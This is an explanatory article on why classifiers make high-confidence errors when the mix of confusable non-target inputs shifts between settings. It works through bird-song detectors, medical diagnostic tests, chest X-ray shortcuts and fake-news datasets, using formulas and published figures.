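# Confident errors of classifiers under distribution shift with confounded categories

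## What a confident error is and which shifts produce it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, sound recordings or texts, into categories. Most classifiers return each answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Every classifier makes some, and its developers normally estimate how many by testing it on labelled examples, which are inputs whose true category a person has already determined. That estimate holds for inputs like those in the test. When people use the classifier in another place or season, the inputs may differ, and confident errors that were rare in the test may become common. Researchers call such a difference in inputs a distribution shift.

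Many of these errors involve a target category, which the classifier is meant to report, and a confusable category, which shares some of the features the classifier uses to recognise the target. A test with few confusable inputs gives little information about how the classifier will perform when there are many.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score for each of K categories. In *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), the scores add up to 1, the category with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is the confidence. A detector is a classifier with two categories, the target and everything else, so one score is enough. The user sets a threshold, and the detector reports the target whenever the score reaches it. Raising the threshold removes some false reports but also some true ones.

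Take a cat detector that processes 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a cat (the counts are invented).

| | Reported as cat | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| No cat | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of target inputs that the detector reports as targets, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-target inputs that it reports as targets, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of reported targets that are targets, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

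Precision also depends on how common the target is. If φ stands for the target's share of all inputs (its prevalence), TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) amounts to:

precision = TPR × φ / (TPR × φ + FPR × (1 − φ))

If the same detector is run on 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show cats, it still detects 90 of the cats but now also produces 495 false positives. Precision drops to 15% although the detector has not changed. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) applies the same test to 22 common measures. When prevalence was set to 1% and the true and false positive rates were held fixed, the values of 11 measures changed.

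Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which a well-calibrated model gets 90 right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Y is the true category, Ŷ the predicted one and P̂ the confidence. This probability is defined over a particular collection of inputs, so good calibration on one collection does not guarantee it on another.

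Well-calibrated classifiers still make confident errors, since 10 of every 100 predictions made with 90% confidence are wrong. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, note that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce a substantial number of "silent failures", their name for confident errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated all its classifiers before searching for such errors, so that the errors it found would be systematic mistakes and not a by-product of badly scaled scores.

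### A detector for one bird species

Suppose ecologists train a detector to monitor one bird species by its song. They train and test it at a site where another species with a similar song is rare, and it does well. They then run it with the same threshold at a second site, where both species are common. Many of the similar species' songs score above the threshold, so the detector produces many reports of the target from hours when only the other species was singing. The first site is the source setting, and the second is the new setting.

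A new setting can also be a new season at the same spot. Jahn, Ganchev and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Sound Recognition Provides Insights into the Behavioral Ecology*, ran a detector for the Southern Lapwing, a ground-dwelling shorebird, on a year of recordings from one station in Brazil's Pantanal wetlands. A bird sound expert then checked a random sample of the reports from April to September 2013. Precision was 48% in April and 97% in July. (Jahn and colleagues write "false positive rate" for 100% minus precision, which is a different quantity from the false positive rate defined above.)

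Lapwings called far more in July, which by itself raises precision, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the number of false reports also fell. At that precision, roughly 1,640 of April's 3,159 reports were false, compared with roughly 270 of July's 8,899. The species behind the errors also changed. From April to June, when floodwater covered the pasture most of the time, the majority were waterbirds, especially the Limpkin and the Wattled Jacana. From July to September, common landbirds such as the Great Kiskadee set off most of the false reports.

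### Four kinds of shift

Here, p(y) is how often each category occurs, p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(x|y) is how often each input occurs within a given category, and p(y|x) is the probability of each category given the input. The kinds of shift differ in which of these change.

In a label shift, the category frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each category, p(x|y), stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on shift in language data, gives diagnosing an illness from its symptoms as a typical case. The bird detector faces a label shift when the target species arrives in larger numbers in spring but its song stays the same.

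In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then receives cartoons, where a cat should still be labelled a cat. Bird sound classifiers face a similar shift when they train on focal recordings, made by pointing a microphone at one animal, and then process soundscapes from an unattended recorder. *Perch 2.0* (2025), which presents a general model for animal sounds, treats focal recordings and soundscapes as qualitatively different and uses soundscapes to test generalisation.

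A mix shift changes the proportions of subgroups inside a class. The thesis calls this "sub-population shift" and describes the training data as a mixture α₁q₁ + … + α_Kq_K of K subgroups, which have different weights, β₁ to β_K, in the new setting. For a detector, the class to watch is the large, varied one that contains everything except the target. The negative mix is the proportions of the non-target categories within that class. When the bird detector moves to the second site, the similar species makes up a larger share of the negative mix, and the false positive rate rises.

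Whether this counts as a mix shift or a label shift depends on the labels. If every species has its own label, it is a label shift, because each species still sounds the same. If all the other species share the label "not the target", it is a mix shift, because the same event changes p(x|y) for that label, which violates the assumption behind corrections for a pure label shift.

In the remaining kind of shift, a category never seen in training appears, such as a frog at the second site whose call was in none of the training recordings. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, write the new data as a mixture, with a share α from the novel category and 1 − α from the known ones. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) covers the milder case in which the known categories change only in frequency, while Chaudhari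 and colleagues let them change in other ways too. In their worked example, a classifier knows two kinds of indoor scene, "shopping" and "workplace". The new images include mountains and hills, and the proportions of the two known classes, and of the hidden subtypes within each, have also changed.

Each of these definitions assumes that something stays fixed, and one event can satisfy several of them. If the input alone determines the category, a mix shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so it is also a covariate shift. Several shifts can also happen at once. At the second bird site, both the target and the similar species are more common. The first change raises precision and the second lowers it, so the net effect depends on the size of each. The thesis also lists concept shift, in which the meaning of the label changes, as when a slur is an insult from one speaker and a reclaimed word from another.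 In that case, people disagree about what counts as an error.

Some shifts do much more harm than others. Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant skin lesions. In testing, they discarded cases one at a time, least confident first, and averaged the error rate on the remaining cases over all the steps. With the plain confidence score, this average was 0.5% on images like the training images, 0.8% on images from clinics held out of training, and 49% on two held-out lesion subtypes. The labels were still "benign" and "malignant", so a user could not have detected the new subtypes from the list of categories. Some of the gap may come from different shares of malignant images in the test sets, which also affect the error rate.

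### When a shift leads to confident errors

A shift can also produce errors that nearly all have low confidence. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on 24 classes of birds and frogs from Puerto Rico and ran it on recordings from the Zambezi Valley in Zimbabwe. None of the 24 occurs there, so any class it predicted was wrong. Its median confidence was 0.82 on Puerto Rican calls but 0.19 on the 720 Zimbabwean clips, only 0.1% of which scored above 0.5.

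Saeed and colleagues used BirdNET, a classifier that covers more than 6,000 bird species, at a zoo in Abu Dhabi. It reported the Tawny Owl 466 times with a confidence of at least 0.5, and in some cases as high as 0.999. The Tawny Owl is a woodland bird with no plausible wild population in Abu Dhabi in July. Saeed and colleagues attribute the reports to captive animals or to sounds that did not come from birds. They infer this from geography, and no expert verified the clips, so some may have recorded a captive owl.

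The effect of a shift depends on whether the new inputs carry the features that the classifier associates with a category. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in those data, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone, although noses and whiskers would also separate them. If it does, it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Colour is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category. White dogs and cats are confounded categories because light colour never varies independently of being a cat in the training data. The confounding causes no visible errors as long as every dog is black.

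Field recordings contain many such inputs. *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes* (2025) describes a bird classifier that, on continuous recordings, received a much wider range of sounds than its training classes covered. Many of these sounds were close to a known class in the features the classifier computed. To reduce false reports, its developers collected 1,893 sounds that had caused them at one site and trained the classifier to assign similar sounds to an extra class.

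### Two senses of co-occurrence

When ecologists say that two species occur together, they may mean that both live at the site or that both are audible in the same recording. The two situations affect a detector differently.

The target and a confusable category co-occur in a setting when both appear among its inputs, even if no single input contains both. The target species and the similar species co-occur in this sense at the bird detector's second site. A clip there with only the similar species is a non-target input, so reporting the target on it is a false positive.

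Co-occurrence in one input means that both categories appear in the same image, recording or text. If both birds sing in one clip and the detector reports the target, the report is correct for the clip even if the other bird's song triggered it, so a count by clip doesn't include that mistake. Jahn and colleagues used a stricter rule for the lapwing, counting a report as false if its start and end times matched another species, even when a faint lapwing was calling in the background. Overlap can also add errors. *Assemblage of Focal Species Recognizers* notes that earlier studies of acoustic identification typically linked false positives to recordings with several species and to overlapping calls.

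### Why confident errors matter more than hesitant ones

Organisations that use classifiers usually have a plan for doubtful cases, such as not reporting results that score below a threshold. In health care, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends that control pass to a human doctor when a diagnosis network has low confidence. In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) describe photo labelling in which a person checks a picture only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. A confident error scores above the threshold, so these safeguards miss it.

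*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls such errors "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, and calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Lakkaraju and colleagues later adopted both terms. Attenberg and colleagues consider a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. A credit card company eventually hears about missed fraud from its customers, but this firm may never find out that its model passed a hateful page as harmless. Checking the pages with the lowest-confidence predictions does not help much, because the confident errors are among the high-confidence predictions, and finding them takes a deliberate search.

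The errors also tend to come in groups. Attenberg and colleagues found that the mistakes their human testers uncovered looked like coherent areas the model had missed rather than stray outliers. A sound that sets off the ecologists' detector once will probably do so again, so longer recording does not average the errors away. Instead, the false reports accumulate and look like good evidence that the species is present.

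Raising the confidence threshold removes false reports more effectively for some species than for others. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* describes a test of BirdNET on 20 grassland species in Nebraska. For 11 species, every false report had a confidence below 0.5, but for the Blue Grosbeak the highest was 0.914. At the Abu Dhabi zoo, even a threshold of 0.99 would have let through some false reports of the Tawny Owl.

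## How the mix of non-target inputs sets the false positive rate

A detector's false positive rate is an average over every input that is not the target. At the ecologists' sites, those inputs include wind, insects, traffic and the songs of other birds. The detector almost never mistakes wind for the target, but it often mistakes the similar species for it. The rate measured in a test therefore depends on how much of each sound the test contains.

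### The pooled rate as a weighted sum

Divide the non-target inputs into categories numbered 1 to m. Let wₖ be the share of category k among all non-target inputs, so that w₁ to wₘ add up to 1 and together describe the negative mix. Let fₖ be the false positive rate within category k. A non-target input belongs to category k with probability wₖ, and if it does, it causes a false report with probability fₖ. Adding up the categories gives the pooled false positive rate:

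FPR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Putting this sum into the earlier formula for precision, with φ again standing for prevalence, gives:

precision = TPR × φ / (TPR × φ + (w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ) × (1 − φ))

The category rates fₖ depend on the classifier, the threshold and what each category's inputs look or sound like, while the shares wₖ depend only on where people use the classifier. A test that reports a single false positive rate combines these rates and shares.

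Medical researchers usually use specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) gives a more general version of the sum, in which specificity in a new population is a weighted average over the disease-free cases from the old one. The weights can vary between individual cases as well as between categories.

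### The bird detector at two sites

Suppose the target species sings in 5% of clips at both of the ecologists' sites, and the detector finds 90% of those clips. It also reports the target in 0.1% of clips with unrelated sounds and 40% of clips with the similar species. The similar species makes up 1% of the non-target clips at the first site and 30% at the second. These figures are invented.

The pooled false positive rate at the first site is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 0.5%. At the second site it is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 12.1%. The counts for 100,000 clips at each site are as follows.

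| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with the target | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True reports | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Clips with the similar species only | 950 | 28,500 |
| False reports from these clips | 380 | 11,400 |
| Clips with unrelated sounds only | 94,050 | 66,500 |
| False reports from these clips | 94 | 67 |
| Pooled false positive rate | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Precision | 90% | 28% |

The ecologists use the same model and threshold at both sites, the target is equally common, and the detector finds it just as often. Only the mix of the other 95% of clips differs. If the threshold is high, all of the roughly 11,500 false reports at the second site are confident errors.

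A change in prevalence would have to be very large to lower precision as much. At the first site, precision would fall to 28% only if the target dropped from 5% of clips to about 0.2%. Half of all reports are already false when the similar species makes up about 12% of the non-target clips, a smaller share than in the example.

Nobody could predict this from the pooled rate at the first site. Suppose another detector also finds 90% of the target clips but falsely reports 0.5% of the clips of every non-target sound. At the first site it has the same false positive rate and precision as the ecologists' detector, and it keeps both at the second site. A list of false reports by species would distinguish the two detectors, because the similar species makes up 1% of the non-target clips at the first site but causes 80% of the false reports from the ecologists' detector there.

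The calculation assumes that the category rates of 0.1% and 40% are the same at both sites. They would differ if, for example, the similar species had a different dialect at the second site or the recorder there picked up more noise.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medicine has long had the same problem. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* describes an early view, held by Ledley and Lusted, that specificity and sensitivity (the medical name for the true positive rate) depend on the disease but not on the population. If so, one hospital could measure them once and every other hospital could use the results. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study could misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening,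 and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call the resulting variation between populations the "spectrum effect", while others call it "spectrum bias".

For people without the disease, the effect arises partly because few markers are specific to one disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure. Its level can also rise in kidney failure and in pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). A study that compared heart failure patients with healthy volunteers would include neither condition and would find few false positives, while a hospital with many kidney patients would find more.

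Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study of the test compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, at which a positive result would be right only 50% of the time. The drop in specificity alone would lower the figure from 78% to 57%. The orthopaedic controls presumably included few people with viral throat infections, which the doctor needs the test to distinguish from bacterial ones.

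Prevalence and the mix of negatives often change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. One reason is that many diseases are diagnosed by a cutoff on a continuous measure, such as blood sugar in diabetes. Where more people are above the cutoff, more of the others are just below it, where a slightly inaccurate test is most likely to misclassify them. Recalculating precision for a new prevalence therefore corrects only part of the error.

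Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, measured the effect for the cervical smear test. They analysed data on 1,781 women in France, of whom 1,320 came for routine screening and 461 came to referral clinics after an abnormal smear. Every woman had a smear, a test for human papillomavirus (HPV, which causes cervical cancer) and a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification). Doctors took a biopsy if the colposcopy showed anything abnormal, and used the results to determine who had cancer or a precancerous lesion. Pathologists read the smears once in routine conditions. Two others then reread them without knowing the women's histories and settled any disagreements.

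The table gives the false positive rates that follow from the published specificities, for women who had neither cancer nor a precancerous lesion.

| Women without disease | Number | Routine reading | Blind reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV-negative | 1,171 | 7% | 7% |
| HPV-positive | 255 | 24% | 24% |
| Screening | 1,250 | 6% | 8% |
| Referral clinic | 176 | 40% | 23% |

HPV infection without a lesion is a confusable category because the virus changes how cells look. In routine reading, the false positive rate is about 10% when averaged over disease-free women with and without HPV, weighted by the size of each group. If half of the disease-free women carried the virus and the rate within each group stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 15.5%.

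That condition did not hold between the screening and referral settings. The false positive rate in the referral clinics was 40%, and a weighted average of 7% and 24% cannot exceed 24%, so the rates within the groups must have risen too. Elie and Coste attribute much of the difference between settings to pathologists who knew the clinical history. In the blind reading, the rate in referral clinics was 23%. The HPV mix could explain the remaining excess only if nearly all the disease-free women in those clinics carried the virus, so other differences probably contributed.

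Leaving related infections out of the controls can also make a diagnostic test look more specific. Ley, Thriemer and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment and comparative analysis of a rapid diagnostic test (Tubex®)*, evaluated a rapid typhoid test on blood samples from Tanzanian children in hospital. Typhoid is a Salmonella infection, and the test was falsely positive for 9 of 49 controls with other Salmonella infections and 3 of 57 with unrelated infections. Specificity was 89% with both groups as controls and 95% with only the unrelated infections (the article prints 97%, but its counts give 54 of 57). The numbers are small, and Ley and colleagues found no significant difference between the two specificities.

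The true positive rate is also a weighted sum, taken over the varieties of the target. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared how well microscopy found the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in infected patients from Portugal and Mozambique, with the same pathologists examining both sets of samples. The true positive rate (sensitivity) was 96% in Portugal and 66% in Mozambique, where sparse colonisation, which is harder to see, was more common. The bird example avoids this complication by keeping the true positive rate at 90%.

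### Measuring each kind of negative separately

Some recent evaluations of classifiers report a false positive rate for each kind of non-target input. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) does so for models that detect bowel injury in abdominal CT scans of trauma patients. It compares 50 patients without abdominal disease or injury with 58 who had injuries to solid organs, such as the liver or spleen, but not to the bowel. RadDINO, a general-purpose medical image model, falsely reported bowel injury in none of the 50 patients and half of the 58. All five models tested did worse on the patients with organ injuries, although the best lost only 12 percentage points of specificity. The exact rates are uncertain with groups this small, but RadDINO's fall in specificity from 100% to 50% is too large to be due to chance.

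*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for company names. The task is to decide whether two supplier records belong to companies with the same ultimate owner, so that a buyer can total its spending with each corporate group. Gupta built a benchmark of 54,864 pairs of names from United States federal contract records, in which suppliers report their own parent company. Each non-matching pair consists of a company and the parent of a different corporate family. Gupta chose some of these pairs at random, some because the names share a distinctive word, and some because they share a "blocking key", a feature such as a word in the name.

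Blocking keys matter because organisations use them to choose which pairs to classify. The 114,230 companies in the records form about 6.5 billion possible pairs, too many to compare in detail, so a quick filter first selects the pairs that share a key. This removes nearly all the easy negatives before the classifier runs.

Gupta tested five matching methods. On random pairs, every method's false match rate rounded to 0.0%. The rates ranged from 1.0% to 6.5% on pairs that shared a distinctive word, and from 0.5% to 3.2% on pairs that shared a blocking key.

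| Kind of non-matching pair | Three-letter sequences | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared distinctive word | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Shared blocking key | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The first method compares the three-letter sequences in the two names, and MiniLM is a small neural language model. If each kind of pair makes up a third of the negatives, the pooled false positive rate is 2.6% for the first method and 3.0% for MiniLM, so the simpler method looks better. MiniLM looks better if all the negatives come through the blocking filter. In a test with random pairs alone, there would be no difference between them, and both would appear to have almost perfect precision.

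Confusable negatives were a small minority at the first bird site, but they can be the majority. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) covers classifiers that identify certain kinds of transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, such as trades on decentralised exchanges. Each transaction leaves a log that records the type of each event and the program that produced it. In the second half of 2025, 76% of non-trade transactions contained at least one combination of program and event type that also occurred in trades in the training data. False positive rates were higher on these transactions than on other non-trades. Similarly, safety classifiers for language models raise false alarms more often on some subjects than on others.

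### What a calculation for a new prevalence leaves out

People often prepare a classifier for a new setting by keeping its measured true and false positive rates and recalculating precision for the new prevalence. Some methods also correct the classifier's scores for the new prevalence. The precision calculation is sound as long as both rates stay the same, and the false positive rate usually stays the same only if the mix of non-target inputs has not changed.

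Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested it on a detector of economic announcements. The detector scans the prices of a stock index future and reports an announcement when the price moves unusually far within two minutes. Official calendars show which announcements really took place. Huang and colleagues ran the detector on three sets of candidate times:

- Scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve, which all produced an announcement. Precision was 100%.
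- The first Friday of each month, when the US jobs report usually comes out. An announcement took place on 82% of these dates, and precision was 91%.
- Business days 6 to 16 of each month, to find inflation reports. Only 10.5% of these dates had one, and precision was 18%.

The formula, using each set's own prevalence and true positive rate, predicted a precision of 17.7% on the third set, close to the measured 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have given 95.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that true and false positive rates carry over from one set to another, but precision does not.

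Their counts support this for the false positive rate, which was 31% (11 of 36) on Fridays without a jobs report and 35% on days without an inflation report. The rates were probably similar because the negatives in both sets were ordinary price movements, with no confusable category whose share could change. The true positive rate did not carry over, since the detector found 90% of the Federal Reserve announcements but only about two thirds of the jobs and inflation reports. The bird detector shows that the false positive rate does not always carry over either.

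*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on whether slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and others from healthy volunteers. The researchers then reweighted the patients' slices so that the share with an abnormality ranged from 10% to 90%, while each model's sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed. This changed the prevalence of abnormalities, not the mix of negative slices, although the paper calls it a change in "case mix". Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong 17% of the time at the original prevalence of 70%, and 81% of the time at 10%.

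Across all slices from patients and volunteers combined, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.97 for both correct and incorrect "yes" answers, so it would not have helped a doctor pick out the wrong ones.

The study also gives reason to doubt that specificity would stay fixed in a real clinic. Gemma-4-12B wrongly reported an abnormality in 30% of the patients' normal slices and 47.5% of the volunteers' slices. InternVL2.5-8B showed the opposite pattern, with false positive rates of 38.5% for patients and 4.3% for volunteers. A single specificity therefore cannot describe both groups. However, these gaps do not isolate the effect of the medical condition, because the two groups' images came from different scanners and only the patients' images had the skull digitally removed.

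Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, applied the prevalence calculation to detectors of AI-generated images. They compared the best single detector with an ensemble that combined several detectors' scores, using 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. Both classified 94.7% of the images correctly, but the single detector missed more of the generated faces, while the ensemble wrongly flagged 66 real faces compared with the single detector's 7.

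| Share of images that are AI-generated | Precision, best single detector | Precision, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 99% | 94% |
| 1% (calculated) | 57% | 13% |

Singh and colleagues chose 1% as a plausible share for a general stream of online content. At that share, nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's reports would be false, even though it was as accurate as the single detector in the test.

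These precision figures are still based on the assumption that the real images in the stream resemble those in the test, which were all aligned photographs of faces. The real and generated faces in the test also differed in their JPEG compression, so much that the file header alone was enough to tell them apart. A detector that relied on this difference could have a quite different false positive rate on other photographs. When Singh and colleagues ran the same detectors on 80 images, nearly all of them screenshots, they could not show that any detector separated real from generated images better than chance. That sample is too small to give a reliable false positive rate for screenshots. A general stream would also contain drawings, product pictures and photographs that websites have recompressed, each with its own false positive rate.

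## How training data leaves out the features that separate similar categories

In the bird example, the detector reports the target on 40% of clips with the similar species but on only 0.1% of clips with unrelated sounds. The training data can cause a gap like this. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on labelled examples, so the classifier can rely on any feature that separates those examples. If the training clips contain the target, wind and insects but almost no songs of the similar species, pitch alone may be enough to identify the target. Even if the two birds differ clearly in rhythm, the detector may never learn to use it, because doing so would correct hardly any training errors.

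### A worked example with two features

Suppose the detector measures only the pitch and rhythm of each sound. In this made-up example, every target in the training data has the values (3, 1) and every other sound has (−3, −1). The similar species does not appear in the training data. It has the values (3, −1), so it shares the target's pitch but has a different rhythm.

Many straight lines separate the two groups of training examples. A maximum-margin classifier uses the line that lies as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. Here, that line passes midway between (3, 1) and (−3, −1), at a right angle to the line joining them, which gives pitch three times the weight of rhythm. The classifier computes a logit, a score that can take any value, and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1:

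logit = c × (3 × pitch + rhythm)

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Training sets the scale c, which usually grows as training continues. With c = 0.5, a target gets a logit of 0.5 × (9 + 1) = 5 and a confidence of 99.3%. The similar species gets 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 4 and a confidence of 98.2%.

A classifier that used rhythm alone would also separate the training examples perfectly, and it would classify the similar species correctly. The maximum-margin rule excludes it because its line would lie only 1 unit from the nearest example. The distance is 3 units with pitch alone and 3.16 with the 3-to-1 weighting. All three classifiers would score 100% on test clips like the training clips, so their scores on such a test would not distinguish them.

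If the training data also includes one clip of the similar species, labeled "not the target", only rhythm can separate the two, because they have the same pitch. The new maximum-margin classifier puts all its weight on rhythm. The table shows its results, again scaled so that the target has a logit of 5.

| Sound | (Pitch, rhythm) | Confidence before adding the clip | Confidence after adding it |
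|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (3, 1) | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Other sounds | (−3, −1) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Similar species | (3, −1) | 98.2% | 0.7% |

One example is enough here because the classifier must separate all the training examples with a straight line. A classifier that tolerates a few training errors could treat the clip as noise, and a large neural network could memorise it and still use pitch for everything else.

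The missing examples are also hard to find. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-feature example to study active learning, in which people label only the inputs that the classifier is least sure about. When the two features nearly always vary together in the training data, the maximum-margin line tilts, and the classifier gives confident wrong answers over a large region. Active learning does not select inputs from that region because they lie far from the line. If the ecologists' recordings also contained clips with a pitch about halfway between the two groups, those clips would lie closer to the line than clips of the similar species, so ecologists using active learning would label them first.

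### Features that appear together in one image

Pitch is part of the target's song, whereas a shortcut feature, like coat colour in the cats and dogs example, has nothing to do with what defines the category.

Classifiers trained on chest X-rays can learn a well-documented shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a drain, a tube that shows clearly on the X-ray. Because the disease and the tube often appear in the same image, a classifier can get many training images right by detecting the tube.

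Studies of this problem usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues later found the same pattern in two X-ray collections.

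*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested the X-ray classifier CheXNet. CheXNet performed poorly when none of the patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, and improved as the share with a tube rose. This is a serious weakness in practice because patients without a tube are often those doctors have not yet treated. Patients who have a tube for another reason, such as fluid around the lung, can be misclassified as having a pneumothorax.

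The damage depends on how often the confounded categories appear separately in the training data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an extreme case with 1,152 X-rays, where 576 show both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 show neither. A classifier could fit these labels by detecting either one. The training images in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) are less extreme, since 75% of the positive images contain a drain and 75% of the negative images do not. A classifier that detected only drains would get a quarter of these images wrong, so training can still teach it the difference.

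Many objects usually appear together in ordinary photographs. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) counted how often labels occur together in MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Among the 20 most common labels, 91% of images with a backpack also showed a person, as did 80% of those with a motorcycle. They then trained two older networks and used software to highlight the image regions behind each prediction. For "tennis racket", the highlighted regions often showed people. This small case study suggests that the network used the player as a clue, but a direct test would need pictures of players without rackets.

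### Positives and negatives from different sources

A dataset can contain a shortcut in almost every example if its positives and negatives come from different sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a dataset that many researchers use to train fake-news detectors. Its 21,417 real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher supplied both kinds, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting false claims or by recognizing house style.

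Verma first trained a classifier on the articles' subject labels alone. It identified every fake article, because the real and fake articles have no subject label in common. Verma measured the classifiers that read the text by F1, a score of up to 1 that combines precision and the true positive rate. Removing the agency's name and all duplicate articles lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. Much of the useful information was in habits of style, such as "said" and the names of weekdays in agency reports, or "video" and "featured image" on websites.

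Verma then tested a simple word-frequency classifier on a random sample of articles, on articles newer than the training articles, and on articles about subjects that were not in the training data. In the last test, the real news covered US politics in training and world news in testing. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Test articles | Share that are fake | AUROC | Precision | False positive rate |
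|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 46% | 0.9995 | 99% | 0.6% |
| Newer articles | 11% | 0.9993 | 97% | 0.4% |
| Other subjects | 12% | 0.987 | 70% | 5.5% |

On other subjects, the classifier still ranked articles very well, with an AUROC of 0.987, but 30% of the articles it reported as fake were real. The AUROC can be high despite these errors because it does not depend on how common fake articles are or on the threshold. Real articles outnumbered fake ones by more than seven to one, so a false positive rate of 5.5% meant that many real articles were reported as fake.

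Verma attributes most of the fall in F1 to the smaller share of fake articles and to a threshold that no longer suited the data. But the share was almost the same among the newer articles, where precision was 97%, so it explains little on its own. The larger cause was the false positive rate, which was nearly ten times as high as in the random sample. The training negatives included no world news, and the classifier misclassified some of it as fake. The test does not isolate the effect of subject, because the subject labels also reflect differences in publication and time.

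DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did much worse. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles on the same subjects as its training articles, but 0.26 on other subjects, where it labeled about 77% of the real articles as fake. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds and found a similar drop each time. Apparently the model's greater capacity let it fit the publishers' style more closely, although one model is not enough evidence that all larger models would do the same.

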